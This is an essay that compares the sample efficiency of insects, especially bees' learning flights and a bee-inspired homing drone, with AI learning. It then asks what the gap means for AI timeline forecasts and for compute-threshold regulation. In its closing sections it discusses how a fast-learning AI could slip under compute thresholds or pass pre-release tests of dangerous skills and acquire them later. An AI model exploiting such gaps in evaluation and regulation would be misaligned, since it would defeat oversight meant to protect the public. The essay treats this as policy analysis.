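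An insect uses path integration to face a nest it can't see. Researchers showed this by rotating the magnetic field around a desert ant nest during learning walks. The ants turned to face where the nest would have been according to the rotated field, although the surroundings had not changed. Path integration can therefore supervise visual learning, because it provides the direction of home when the insect stores a view.

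Errors in path integration matter most near the nest. If the bee's running estimate of its position is wrong by 10 centimetres, the direction home can be wrong by 27 degrees when the nest is 20 centimetres away, but by only 3 degrees at 2 metres. Bertrand and Sonntag (2023), in *The potential underlying mechanisms during learning flights*, simulated the error along a bumblebee's flight and found that it stayed lower if the bee reset its estimate each time it came back to the nest. Long, narrow loops also help, because the distance flown is never much greater than the distance from home. Bertrand and Sonntag think the bee learns from seeing the nest while it is near the entrance, and that path integration can take over as the teaching signal once the nest is out of sight.

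Movement also provides information that a single picture lacks. As an insect flies past, near objects sweep across its eyes faster than distant ones. Honeybees can learn the colours and shapes around a feeder on arrival or on departure, but they learn how far away the objects are only when they leave. Distance information helps artificial agents too. In Habitat, agents with a depth sensor did much better than those with a colour camera. Learning distance from movement is the clearest case in which the dense stream seems to matter, rather than a few good snapshots from it.

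Insects spend more time learning a place when remembering it is more useful. Honeybees make longer learning flights after drinking stronger sugar solution, and insects that had trouble finding their nest make much longer flights the next time they leave. Male bumblebees, which leave the nest for good, make no learning flight there but do make one after drinking from a flower. The extra time seems to help, because bees that fly for longer locate the place more accurately when they return.

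It is less clear what the insects store. Researchers trained wood ants to find food midway between two cylinders, then replaced the cylinders with smaller ones. The ants searched close to one cylinder or the other, where it looked as large as the original had during training. This suggests that they had learned how large the cylinder looked from the food. Insects may also store views mainly when they are facing the nest, which would mean they ignore most of what they see.

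### Moving to see better

Ants also stop while travelling and turn on the spot, pausing for about 50 to 150 milliseconds in each of several directions. They do this more when they are new to a route or the view is unfamiliar. Bees scan flowers and patterns from close up before they choose.

*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (2025) tests how much scanning can help a simulated bee tell patterns apart. The bee flies sideways past a pattern and sees it as five overlapping patches in sequence. The patches feed a network modelled on the bee's visual system and mushroom body, in which 50 neurons each come to respond to an edge at a particular angle moving in a particular direction. After 100 exposures to each, the bee has to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, a task on which guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

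| How the simulated bee scanned | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, at a real bee's speed | At least 98% |
| Lower half, at a real bee's speed | At least 96% |
| Whole pattern, at a real bee's speed | 60–63% |
| Three times as fast | 70% |
| Without moving | 60% |

The simulated bees had the same number of exposures and the same kind of network, so the differences came from how they moved. The two signs activated clearly different groups of the 50 neurons when a bee scanned only the lower half of the pattern, but overlapping groups when it scanned the whole pattern.

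The researchers chose where the bee looked, picking the lower half and the lower left corner because real bumblebees scan there. They had also trained the visual part of the network beforehand, without reward, on 50,000 image sequences from photographs of flowers and natural scenes. The bee could not do the task if that part kept random connections. Good movement therefore made each exposure more useful only after the visual part had been trained.

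### A drone that makes a learning flight

*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes Bee-Nav, a method that gives a small drone the same kind of experience. The researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, made the drone learn in five steps:

1. The drone flies expanding loops around its home. In an arena of 10 by 10 metres, the pattern had 36 points, none more than about 2.5 metres from home.
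2. At each point, the drone takes a panoramic picture. It works out where home is by path integration, using a sensor that measures how the ground moves beneath it, a laser that measures height, and gyroscopes.
3. A neural network trains to produce the direction and distance of home, called the home vector, from the picture alone. The smaller network has 868 adjustable numbers and takes up 3.4 kilobytes. The larger has 10,820 and takes up 42.3 kilobytes.
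4. The drone flies off on its task, then uses path integration to fly straight back to where it thinks home is.
5. There it takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives, moves forward and repeats. The step is 10 centimetres plus 13 per cent of the predicted distance, so the drone moves 75 centimetres when it seems to be 5 metres away and 23 centimetres when it seems to be 1 metre away.

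The home vector is relative to the way the drone is facing. If the drone is *x* metres east and *y* metres north of home, and *ψ* is its heading measured anticlockwise from east, then

distance ahead = −*x* cos *ψ* − *y* sin *ψ*

distance to the left = *x* sin *ψ* − *y* cos *ψ*

A drone that is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of home and faces north has a *ψ* of 90 degrees. The formulas give −4 and 3, so home is 4 metres behind it and 3 metres to its left.

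In the small arena, the drone finished within half a metre of home on all 48 homing flights. The Delft team then tested complete trips. The drone succeeded on every flight of 30 to 110 metres, with four or five flights in each of four environments. Over open ground, it succeeded on seven of ten flights of 200 to 600 metres. Its success rate there was 80 per cent on calmer days and 50 per cent in strong wind.

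Path integration only has to bring the drone back into the area it has learned. In 1,000 simulated trips with the drone's usual drift, a circle covering 3.84 per cent of the total flight area contained 99 per cent of the places where the drone ended up. The figure was 3.4 per cent with drift roughly like that of honeybees and 7.6 per cent with drift roughly like that of desert ants. This helps to explain how one short learning flight could let a bee return home from a much larger territory, since it needs to know only the last stretch by sight.

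The network could also find its way home from outside the area it had learned. In simulated forests, it trained on 147 pictures taken within 10 metres of home. It succeeded every time from within that distance, and in some forests from 25 metres away. A program that stored all 147 pictures and looked for the best matches did about as well inside the area, but much worse outside it. The researchers think the network learned to pick out useful landmarks, which it could still recognise when they looked smaller.

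### Why so few pictures are enough

Each of the drone's pictures is labeled with the direction of home. A label accurate to the nearest 10 degrees identifies one of 36 directions, so it contains log₂36, or about 5.2 bits. An RL agent that learned only whether it had succeeded at the end of a 500-step attempt would get at most 1 bit, or 0.002 bits per step, more than 2,000 times less than the drone gets per picture. The Habitat agents had a shaped reward at every step, which narrows the difference. But a reward only measures how good the agent's last action was, whereas a home vector gives the best direction immediately.

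The Delft team also generated many training examples from each picture. Turning on the spot shifts a panorama sideways but doesn't change where home is, so the researchers could create 360 versions of every picture, one for each degree of heading, and recalculate the labels. They then added a copy of each version with altered brightness and contrast. The 36 pictures from the small arena would become 36 × 360 × 2, or about 26,000 training examples. The rotations rely on a prior, since the researchers already knew how a panorama changes when a drone turns.

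Path integration drifts during the learning flight, but the labels don't have to be exact, because any short step less than 90 degrees off course still brings the drone closer to home. In the small arena, most of the network's direction errors were below 40 degrees, and a short step 40 degrees off course makes about 77 per cent of the progress of a perfect one. The drone therefore gets home by a winding path.

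The drone also homed better after a wasp-like flight, in which it reversed direction from one loop to the next, than after a plain spiral, because the network learned misleading cues from the spiral. This is direct evidence that a learner's movements can change how much it learns from its experience.

The first Habitat agents trained for 75 million steps, about two million times the drone's 36 pictures, but they learned to get around buildings in general, while the drone learned one place. The drone's designers also built in path integration, flight control and obstacle avoidance. A fair test would train an RL agent with the same sensors to find the same home, using only a reward for arriving.

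If a few dozen well-placed views are enough, most of the thousands that a bee sees on its flight may be redundant, except for what the motion between them reveals about distance. The choice of views and the teaching signal would then seem to matter more than how closely spaced the views are.

### What the drone leaves open

Most of the training took place on a laptop, after the drone had collected pictures, landed and sent them over. One referee objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, that readers of the first draft had to search the methods section to find this out. The team then trained networks on the drone's own computer as well. All eight test flights succeeded with each set-up, but the routes were less direct after training on the drone. The small network needed 92 steps in total after training on the laptop, 158 after training on the drone when the flight was over, and 128 after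 training on the drone during the flight.

The same referee called the algorithm "interesting but not strikingly original" because the team had already published it in a simulation study. The advance was making it work on real flying robots. A second referee was uneasy about how heavily the method depends on path integration, and thought the paper didn't explain well enough where visual homing would work. The drone can learn only one home at a time. On the open field, the researchers had to lay objects on the ground as landmarks and use the larger network, because the small one wasn't accurate enough there. Some flights failed even though path integration seemed to have brought the drone back into the learned area. The causes included sun glare and the drone tilting in the wind.

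Bee-Nav learns from bee-like experience, but unlike a bee, it adjusts all its network's connections a little at a time, as conventional networks do. The researchers also tried a homing method based on the mushroom body, which worked in an open scene with simple objects around the horizon but not in the cluttered forests. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, versions of the mushroom-body network got 47 and 52 per cent right, compared with 80 and 96 per cent for the two Bee-Nav networks. The model leaves out much of a real mushroom body, so these results don't show that a bee's circuit is weak. Bee-Nav shows that ordinary networks can learn a place from a few dozen pictures if the pictures are good and correctly labelled, as the experience explanation predicts.

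### Rest and replay

When the drone trains in flight, it stores every picture it takes and trains on random samples of them, so it uses each picture many times. RL agents that replay stored steps do the same. Training continues for one minute after the learning flight ends so that the last pictures have time to have an effect.

Animals may also keep learning after an experience, and flies provide some evidence. In *Rest Is Required to Learn an Appetitively-Reinforced Operant Task in Drosophila* (Wiggin, Hsiao and colleagues, 2021), hungry flies walked one at a time along a Y-shaped track. A fly that turned the correct way at the centre, for example left, found sugar at the end of the next arm. Because a left turn led to a different arm each time, the fly couldn't succeed by returning to one place. Each turn was a trial, and each fly completed 140 trials with sugar available.

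In the first experiment, only 11 of 172 flies rested early, meaning they rested for at least three minutes in total during the first 60 rewarded trials. As a group, these flies came to prefer the correct direction, while the 139 flies that rested little did not. A second experiment with a redesigned track gave the same result, with 8 early resters among 103 flies.

Flies that received sugar whichever way they turned had nothing to learn but rested about as often, so rest was not simply a result of learning. Eating seems to bring on rest, since only 2 of 78 flies rested early when there was no sugar. Flies that rested early spent more time beside the sugar, but flies that spent longer there did not learn more.

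Rest may still not be what made the difference. When Wiggin and colleagues used light to switch on sleep-promoting neurons, many more flies rested early, but the resters did not learn. Flies that rest on their own may be in some other state that helps them learn. The title's "required" is also too strong, because in a later experiment with 209 normal flies, those that rested little also improved, though by less than the 19 that rested early. None of these experiments recorded the flies' brain activity during rest, so they can't show whether a fly replays its earlier turns as a drone replays its pictures.

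### Curiosity without a task

Researchers can also train artificial agents to seek out useful experience by giving them an intrinsic reward, which the training program calculates from the agent's own experience instead of from success at a task. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rewards into three families. Curiosity rewards are typically for encountering things that the agent's own model of the world predicts badly. Entropy rewards are for reaching situations unlike those the agent has already seen. Competency rewards are for affecting what the agent senses next, or for developing a range of distinct behaviours.

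Kutscher and colleagues compared 20 such rewards in a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Every tenth of a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Each version trained for 50 million decisions, or about 58 days of simulated time, with no food or other external reward. The team then put the trained agents on a virtual ball in the dark and compared them with nine real flies that had walked on a physical ball.

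Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. The closest match to the flies came from a competency method called DIAYN. At the start of each attempt, the agent receives a randomly chosen label *z*, its "skill", and then collects

*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *π*(*a* | *s*, *z*)

at each decision. Here *s* is what the agent senses and *a* is the action it takes. *q* is a second network's estimate of how likely each skill is, given *s*, and *π* is the probability that the agent would take that action. The first term is higher when the second network can tell from the agent's surroundings and posture which skill it is using, so different skills have to lead to different experiences. The second term rewards the agent for not being too predictable.

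The nine DIAYN skills that Kutscher and colleagues tested differed in their preference for left or right turns, much as the nine flies did. The agent's internal activity predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.5 per cent for activity in one region of the flies' brains. They suggest that each fly may keep to one style of exploring, so that a population explores more than any one fly could.

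The study is about whether the agents resemble flies, and the researchers did not test whether the DIAYN agents went on to learn a task from less experience than untrained ones. The exploration itself took 50 million decisions. The evidence that good exploration speeds up learning is better in mice, where the mutants that explored a labyrinth less efficiently learned the route later.

### Whether this is really another prior

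An objection to this explanation is that an insect's good experience is itself a product of evolution. A bumblebee turns to face its nest on its first flight, before it has seen anything of the outside world. Collett and Hempel de Ibarra quote an earlier writer who compared insect learning to "filling in blanks on a pre-printed form". The bee's innate movements serve as the form that its views fill in. The path integration that labels the views is also innate. Bee-Nav similarly depends on its engineers, who chose both the flight pattern and the teaching signal. Much of the apparent effect of better experience therefore comes from a prior about how to collect it.

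But this prior can be very small. The drone's flight pattern is a spiral that flips from left to right each time it crosses a certain line, and three numbers set its size and detail. Scanning may need even less, because in simulation the circuits that steer an ant towards its goal produce realistic scans by themselves when something interrupts its forward movement. Describing the surroundings of a nest would take far more information than describing how to look at them.

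The instinct also responds to what the insect has already learned. Learning flights get shorter over successive departures, and Bertrand and Sonntag think uncertainty about the way home triggers new ones. Experienced bees also make new learning flights when researchers move their hive. The Habitat agents could not adjust their practice in this way, and kept practising with the same kinds of starting points and goals however well they already handled them. The curriculum that trained DeepMind's AdA did keep choosing tasks at the right level of difficulty, but the agent did not choose them itself.

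## What the gap implies for the timing of jumps in AI capability

Forecasters have already used the bee's brain to estimate when AI might become very powerful. They compared bees and machines on compute, where the bee did badly. The bee needed far fewer examples than the machines, but their method could not directly account for this.

### A bee in an AI forecast

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when developers could afford the compute to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much compute such a system would need, so Cotra used biology to set a range of estimates, called biological anchors, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Cotra warned that the numbers were still changing. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the anchors and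 the weight Cotra gave each one.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that computes as much per second as a brain and gets useful feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
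| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra combined these figures with trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

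The dispute over innate priors greatly affects which estimate in this table applies. If engineers could match the way one person learns in one lifetime, the lifetime anchor would apply. If they first had to repeat evolution's search, they would need 10^41 FLOP, ten trillion times as much.

In support of the method, Cotra claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees while using a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this claim by comparing the bees in Zhang and colleagues' picture-matching experiment with a 2019 image classifier that learned new categories from one example each. The classifier was right 72.8 per cent of the time with five options. The bees were right 60 per cent of the time with four options, which Shor estimated was equivalent to about 55 per cent with five.

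The estimate of compute has five steps:

1. A bee's brain has about a billion synapses. If each passes on a signal 0.3 times a second, and simulating one signal takes 10 FLOP, the synapses need 3 × 10^9 FLOP a second.
2. Its million neurons need 10^4 FLOP a second each to simulate when they fire, or 10^10 in total. The whole brain therefore needs 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP a second.
3. The mushroom bodies contain about a third of the neurons, so the share relevant to the task is about 4 × 10^9.
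4. A bee takes perhaps five seconds to choose a picture, which makes 2 × 10^10 FLOP per choice.
5. A similar 18-layer network needs 5 × 10^8 FLOP for an image 112 pixels wide. Scaling this down to 12 layers and 32 pixels gives 5 × 10^8 × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 3 × 10^7. Shor's own figure is 2 × 10^7.

By Shor's estimate, the bee uses about 1,000 times as much compute as the classifier. Most of the inputs are guesses, including the five seconds. The numbers for synapses and neurons come from a study of the human brain that gives wide ranges. With the study's lowest values, the bee would use about 17 times as much compute as the classifier, and with its highest, about 90,000 times as much. Shor scaled the classifier's figure by depth and image size but not by the width of its layers, and doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute. Shor acknowledged that a direct count from the network's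 description would be more accurate.

Shor then assumed that a transformative model would also need 1,000 times less compute to run than a human brain. This moved the median in Cotra's model from about 2050 to about 2035. Because the estimate was so uncertain, Shor advised moving the median only to 2045.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought the comparison favoured the classifier. The classifier did one job, while a bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement. A bee that lands on the wrong picture may also have wanted to do something else. Shah guessed that the factor should be about 20 rather than 1,000, and he also arrived at a date of roughly 2045.

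Another reader objected that Shor had compared the compute needed to run the two systems, although developers use most of their compute for training. Training compute is the compute per example multiplied by the number of examples. Shor found that machines use less compute per example, and judged that bees need orders of magnitude fewer examples, though the bees may have had useful background knowledge. If engineers could build a system that matched the machine's compute per example and the bee's number of examples, training would take far less compute than either comparison alone suggests.

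### What happened to the forecast

The anchors in Cotra's forecast turned out to matter less than its estimate of algorithmic progress, to which Cotra had given little attention. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast with measured trends. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 per cent. Together with growth in spending and hardware, this made "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, or about 140,000-fold over five years instead of 600-fold. The forecaster John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

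Faster growth also reduces how much the bee comparison changes the forecast. At 3.6-fold a year, developers would need 5.4 years to gain the factor of 1,000 that Shor found, and at 10.7-fold they would need 2.9. At the faster rate, they would gain Shah's factor of 20 in about 15 months. The correction once seemed to move the forecast by as much as 15 years, but it would now move it by three at most.

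Newer forecasts mostly extrapolate from AI's own record. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses measures such as how much AI speeds up programmers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

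Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under even their most aggressive model from three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent.

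Such forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published in February before the new evidence, points out that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. But when recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly been too cautious. Cotra, now at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that forecasts made in January already seemed much too conservative by March. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), however, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent.

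None of the methods that Lifland and colleagues list uses a comparison with brains. These extrapolations would therefore miss a jump that could come from discovering a much more efficient way to learn.

### The argument for a sudden jump

The case for such a jump has four premises:

1. Small brains prove that fast learning is possible on very little hardware.
2. The cause is a method that people can find.
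3. The method would work for much more than navigation.
4. It would run on computers that already exist.

If all four premises are true, one discovery could make AI much more capable without any new chips or data centres, and outsiders would have little warning. The conclusion depends on all four, so someone who gave each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that they are all true at 1 in 16.

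### Small hardware and a long history

The premise about hardware is the most secure. A desktop GPU such as the RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10^13 FLOP a second, roughly 6,000 times Shor's central estimate for a bee's brain and still about 70 times the estimate using the highest values in Shor's ranges. The Bee-Nav drone also uses a very small network to do part of what a bee does.

However, these examples show only that a fast learner can run on little hardware. They don't show that one can be produced with little compute, because the bee's starting point came from evolution and the drone's came from engineers.

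### Whether there is a method to find

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025) makes the fullest case that an undiscovered method exists. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and in his view it largely runs one learning algorithm that starts with random connections. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this cortex learned to farm, do science and build rockets, and evolution could not have prepared them for any of these. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

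How strongly the insect evidence suggests that AI capability could jump suddenly depends on which explanation of the gap is right. If evolution supplied most of the necessary knowledge, pretraining already plays that role in AI, and better priors come from more varied training, which tends to bring gradual progress. DeepMind's AdA needed very long training before it could adapt quickly, and Suomela and colleagues' robots improved only gradually as the number of training places grew. A prior might still be compact enough to find all at once, since it has to fit in a genome, but in the genomic bottleneck experiments a large network had to learn the skill first.

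A sudden jump in AI capability would be more plausible if a learning rule or circuit explained the gap, because one team could publish it and everyone else could copy it in days. But the best-understood insect mechanisms are already public and easy to copy. Lu and Webb's agent copied two of them and still took much longer routes than heavily trained agents, and tests of fly wiring have had mixed results. So the decisive trick, if there is one, is not among the parts that engineers have copied so far.

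If the quality of experience explains the gap, there may be no single method for closing it, because developers would have to work out much of what makes experience good separately for each kind of task.

A common reply to Byrnes is that somebody would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare but gives examples of ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compared the search with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved and carried a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's language model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof supports the idea that an answer can exist for a long time before anyone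 finds it. But it counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. If they can find a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859, they may also help to find a better learning algorithm.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Foom and Doom 1* disagreed about how soon researchers might find the brain's core algorithm. One argued that neuroscience is an old field and has not found such an algorithm, if there is one, so there is little reason to expect it within five or ten years. Another replied that large enough training runs have only recently become cheap, so the earlier decades of failure are weak evidence.

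Few sudden leaps in AI have come from better algorithms alone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. In their small experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that other innovations in the literature contributed less than another tenfold. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gains come from innovations that save more when developers use more compute. Algorithmic progress may therefore largely reflect the growth of data centres.

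DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

Unlike the techniques behind past progress, an insect-like method would have to work with little compute and few examples, so that progress gives no precedent for it. Past progress doesn't rule out such a method either, because the measurements cover only language models and their predecessors. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of the gains, all three to four times a year. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argues that such steady gains depend on how language models use data and compute, and that brain-like AI would not follow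 the same path.

### Beyond finding the way home

Navigation may be unusually easy to learn from few samples, because path integration gives the animal the direction home for each view it sees. A scientist testing a theory or a company planning a product has no internal signal that points towards success, so much of what makes a learning flight efficient may not transfer to such tasks. Consistent with this, insects and fish look like exceptional learners mainly on tasks close to those their ancestors faced.

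People provide better evidence for a general learning method. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, said that current models generalize far worse than people. He argued that evolution might explain why people see and move so well. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he suggested that people may have a better way of learning.

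A weakness of this argument is that a student who learns to program in a few months already has two decades of experience with language, objects and goals. In Dubey and colleagues' study, people playing a video game were far slower when they could not use such knowledge. A better comparison would give a person and a model the same background, which nobody can arrange.

Even if Sutskever and Byrnes are right about people, their argument may not extend to bees. Insects have no cortex, and Zheng and colleagues' mutant mice learned a labyrinth without one. The ability to learn places quickly seems separate from whatever lets people learn science. Engineers could therefore copy the bee's method and get excellent delivery drones but no advance in reasoning.

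### Computers already built

If the method existed, today's computers would probably be powerful enough to run it. A human brain that performed 10^15 FLOP a second, a common central estimate, would perform about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 to train PaLM, a language model from 2022. The brain's figure could be 100 times higher or lower, but developers now train models with far more compute than PaLM used.

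Byrnes expects the requirement to be lower still. He guesses that a human-level system running at human speed would need about one gaming GPU, and that training it from scratch would take 1,000 times less compute than training language models took in 2022. Compared with PaLM, that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 at full speed could perform in about a year and 26 of them in two weeks. His guess rests on his own views about what computations the brain carries out. The training figure is also a little below what 32 years of thinking would take on the lowest estimate of the brain's compute.

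Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight and set its median at 10^28 FLOP, thousands of times the 10^24 above. One reason is that engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones. Another is that the unadjusted anchor would have made transformative AI fairly likely with the compute used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which fell far short of that. But AlphaStar shows only that this much compute was not enough with the methods of its time, and people who expect a jump think a better method is missing.

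A better objection is that experience may be in short supply. A GPU can process data much faster than a brain, but a robot learning in the real world still has to wait for things to happen. If animals learn efficiently because their experience is rich and self-chosen, the limit would be simulators and robots, which are harder to expand quickly than chips.

### How much warning there would be

Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at essentially everything. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run passed both points. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years of research over the same range.

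Byrnes argues that language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but then have difficulty going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player and very little more to surpass everyone. Byrnes expects the hard part of developing a brain-like system to happen while it still looks like a toy.

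Paul Christiano has long argued for smoother progress, partly because developers would use any easy advantage, such as more speed or more copies, to compensate for other weaknesses before AI reached human level. Byrnes replies that something specific would then have to hold the system back for years after it became impressive, and he can't see what it would be. That is a fair challenge, but his own position is also uncertain, since he doesn't know what the algorithm is and so can't know how many further problems it would leave.

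The evidence from sample efficiency suggests that a jump in AI capability would come with some warning. Animals are still more sample-efficient than AI, but the roughly 500-fold gain on Atari games since DQN came in published steps, without a general jump in what AI could do. A method as sample-efficient as a bee's would probably appear first in robots that learned their way around a building or a field in minutes, and robotics companies would notice.

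Even so, a jump can come with little warning. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from almost zero to almost perfect in six months, so the spring scores were a poor guide to how far machines were from learning new games quickly.

### Progress while the gap stayed open

Machines have not matched bees at learning a place from scratch, but AI has advanced very fast. The systems that improved most were language models, which need vast amounts of text. Poor sample efficiency has not been a barrier to most of what AI has learned to do since 2020, because developers could supply more data, more compute or both.

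Astral Codex Ten recalls that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's forecast because he expected a new paradigm to overturn its calculations. As of early 2026 no such shift had occurred, and the scaling trends had mostly held. But Yudkowsky had also argued that powerful AI would come before 2050, either because current methods would produce results quickly or because people would invent better ones. Astral Codex Ten judges him broadly right on that point, since current methods did produce results quickly.

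The sooner current methods would produce powerful AI, the less time an undiscovered method could save. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an algorithm that learns from as little data as a bee would have to appear within months to make much difference to when AI overtakes human researchers. If they are wrong and progress slows because data or money runs short, the gap matters more, because learning from less data would then be the obvious way forward.

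Automated research also changes the odds that someone finds the method. If AI made the whole search 1.7 times as fast, a search that would have taken ten years would take about six. METR's estimated speed-up is for one company's overall progress, so it may not apply to a search that depends on animal experiments. Byrnes considered the possibility that language models would discover the next paradigm and said he wasn't sure he even cared, because he worries about the world after the discovery, whoever makes it.

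As of late 2026, Byrnes's other prediction has held up less well. He wrote in June 2025 that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever developers added to them, and that everyone would find this out quite soon. He said they could not, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Nobody has published a case of a model doing this. But models of this kind have since learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people and found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which leaves far fewer failures that a missing core of intelligence could explain.

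Overall, the insect evidence gives modest support for a sudden jump in AI capability. It shows that the hardware is sufficient, but we can learn little from it about whether there is one method to find, and it gives some reason to doubt that the bee's own method would be general.

### Rules that depend on training compute

Several laws regulate AI models based on their training compute. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The reasoning is that compute is easy to measure and has been a good guide to capability.

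A leap in sample efficiency would weaken that link. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, and a new method lets it learn the same things from a thousandth of the data at the same compute per example, it would need only 10^23, a hundred times below the European threshold. If Byrnes's guess of 2.5 × 10^21 is right, a human-level system would be 4,000 times below the threshold. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one, so knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly. He also thinks the research that leads to such a system will involve testing small models and publishing the results, and he doubts that any government could regulate it.

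Compute thresholds become less effective even without a sudden jump. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^25 after about two years, and a 1,000-fold reduction takes a little over six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes between 20 months and two and a half years. A sudden jump would differ mainly in leaving legislators no time to lower the threshold.

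Limits on compute may also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because there is evidence that many algorithmic innovations pay off mainly at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this evidence as a moderate reason to think that limits on algorithmic research would fail without limits on compute. A method that worked on small hardware would remove this side effect and also defeat the direct purpose of compute limits.

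Laws that set compute thresholds would still be of some use at first. The largest developers would probably use a more efficient method to train more capable models, not smaller ones, and so stay above the thresholds. The models that escaped regulation would come from small companies, universities and individuals, who are now exempt because their models are weak.

Regulators could base the rules on measured capability instead. The European law already allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. But a fast learner is hard to test. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning may fail a test of a dangerous skill and then acquire the skill later. Existing pretrained models pose a mild version of this problem, since GPT-6 Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it. If a system learned new skills as quickly as a bee learns a landscape, a test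 before release would have to measure how fast it learns as well as what it already knows.
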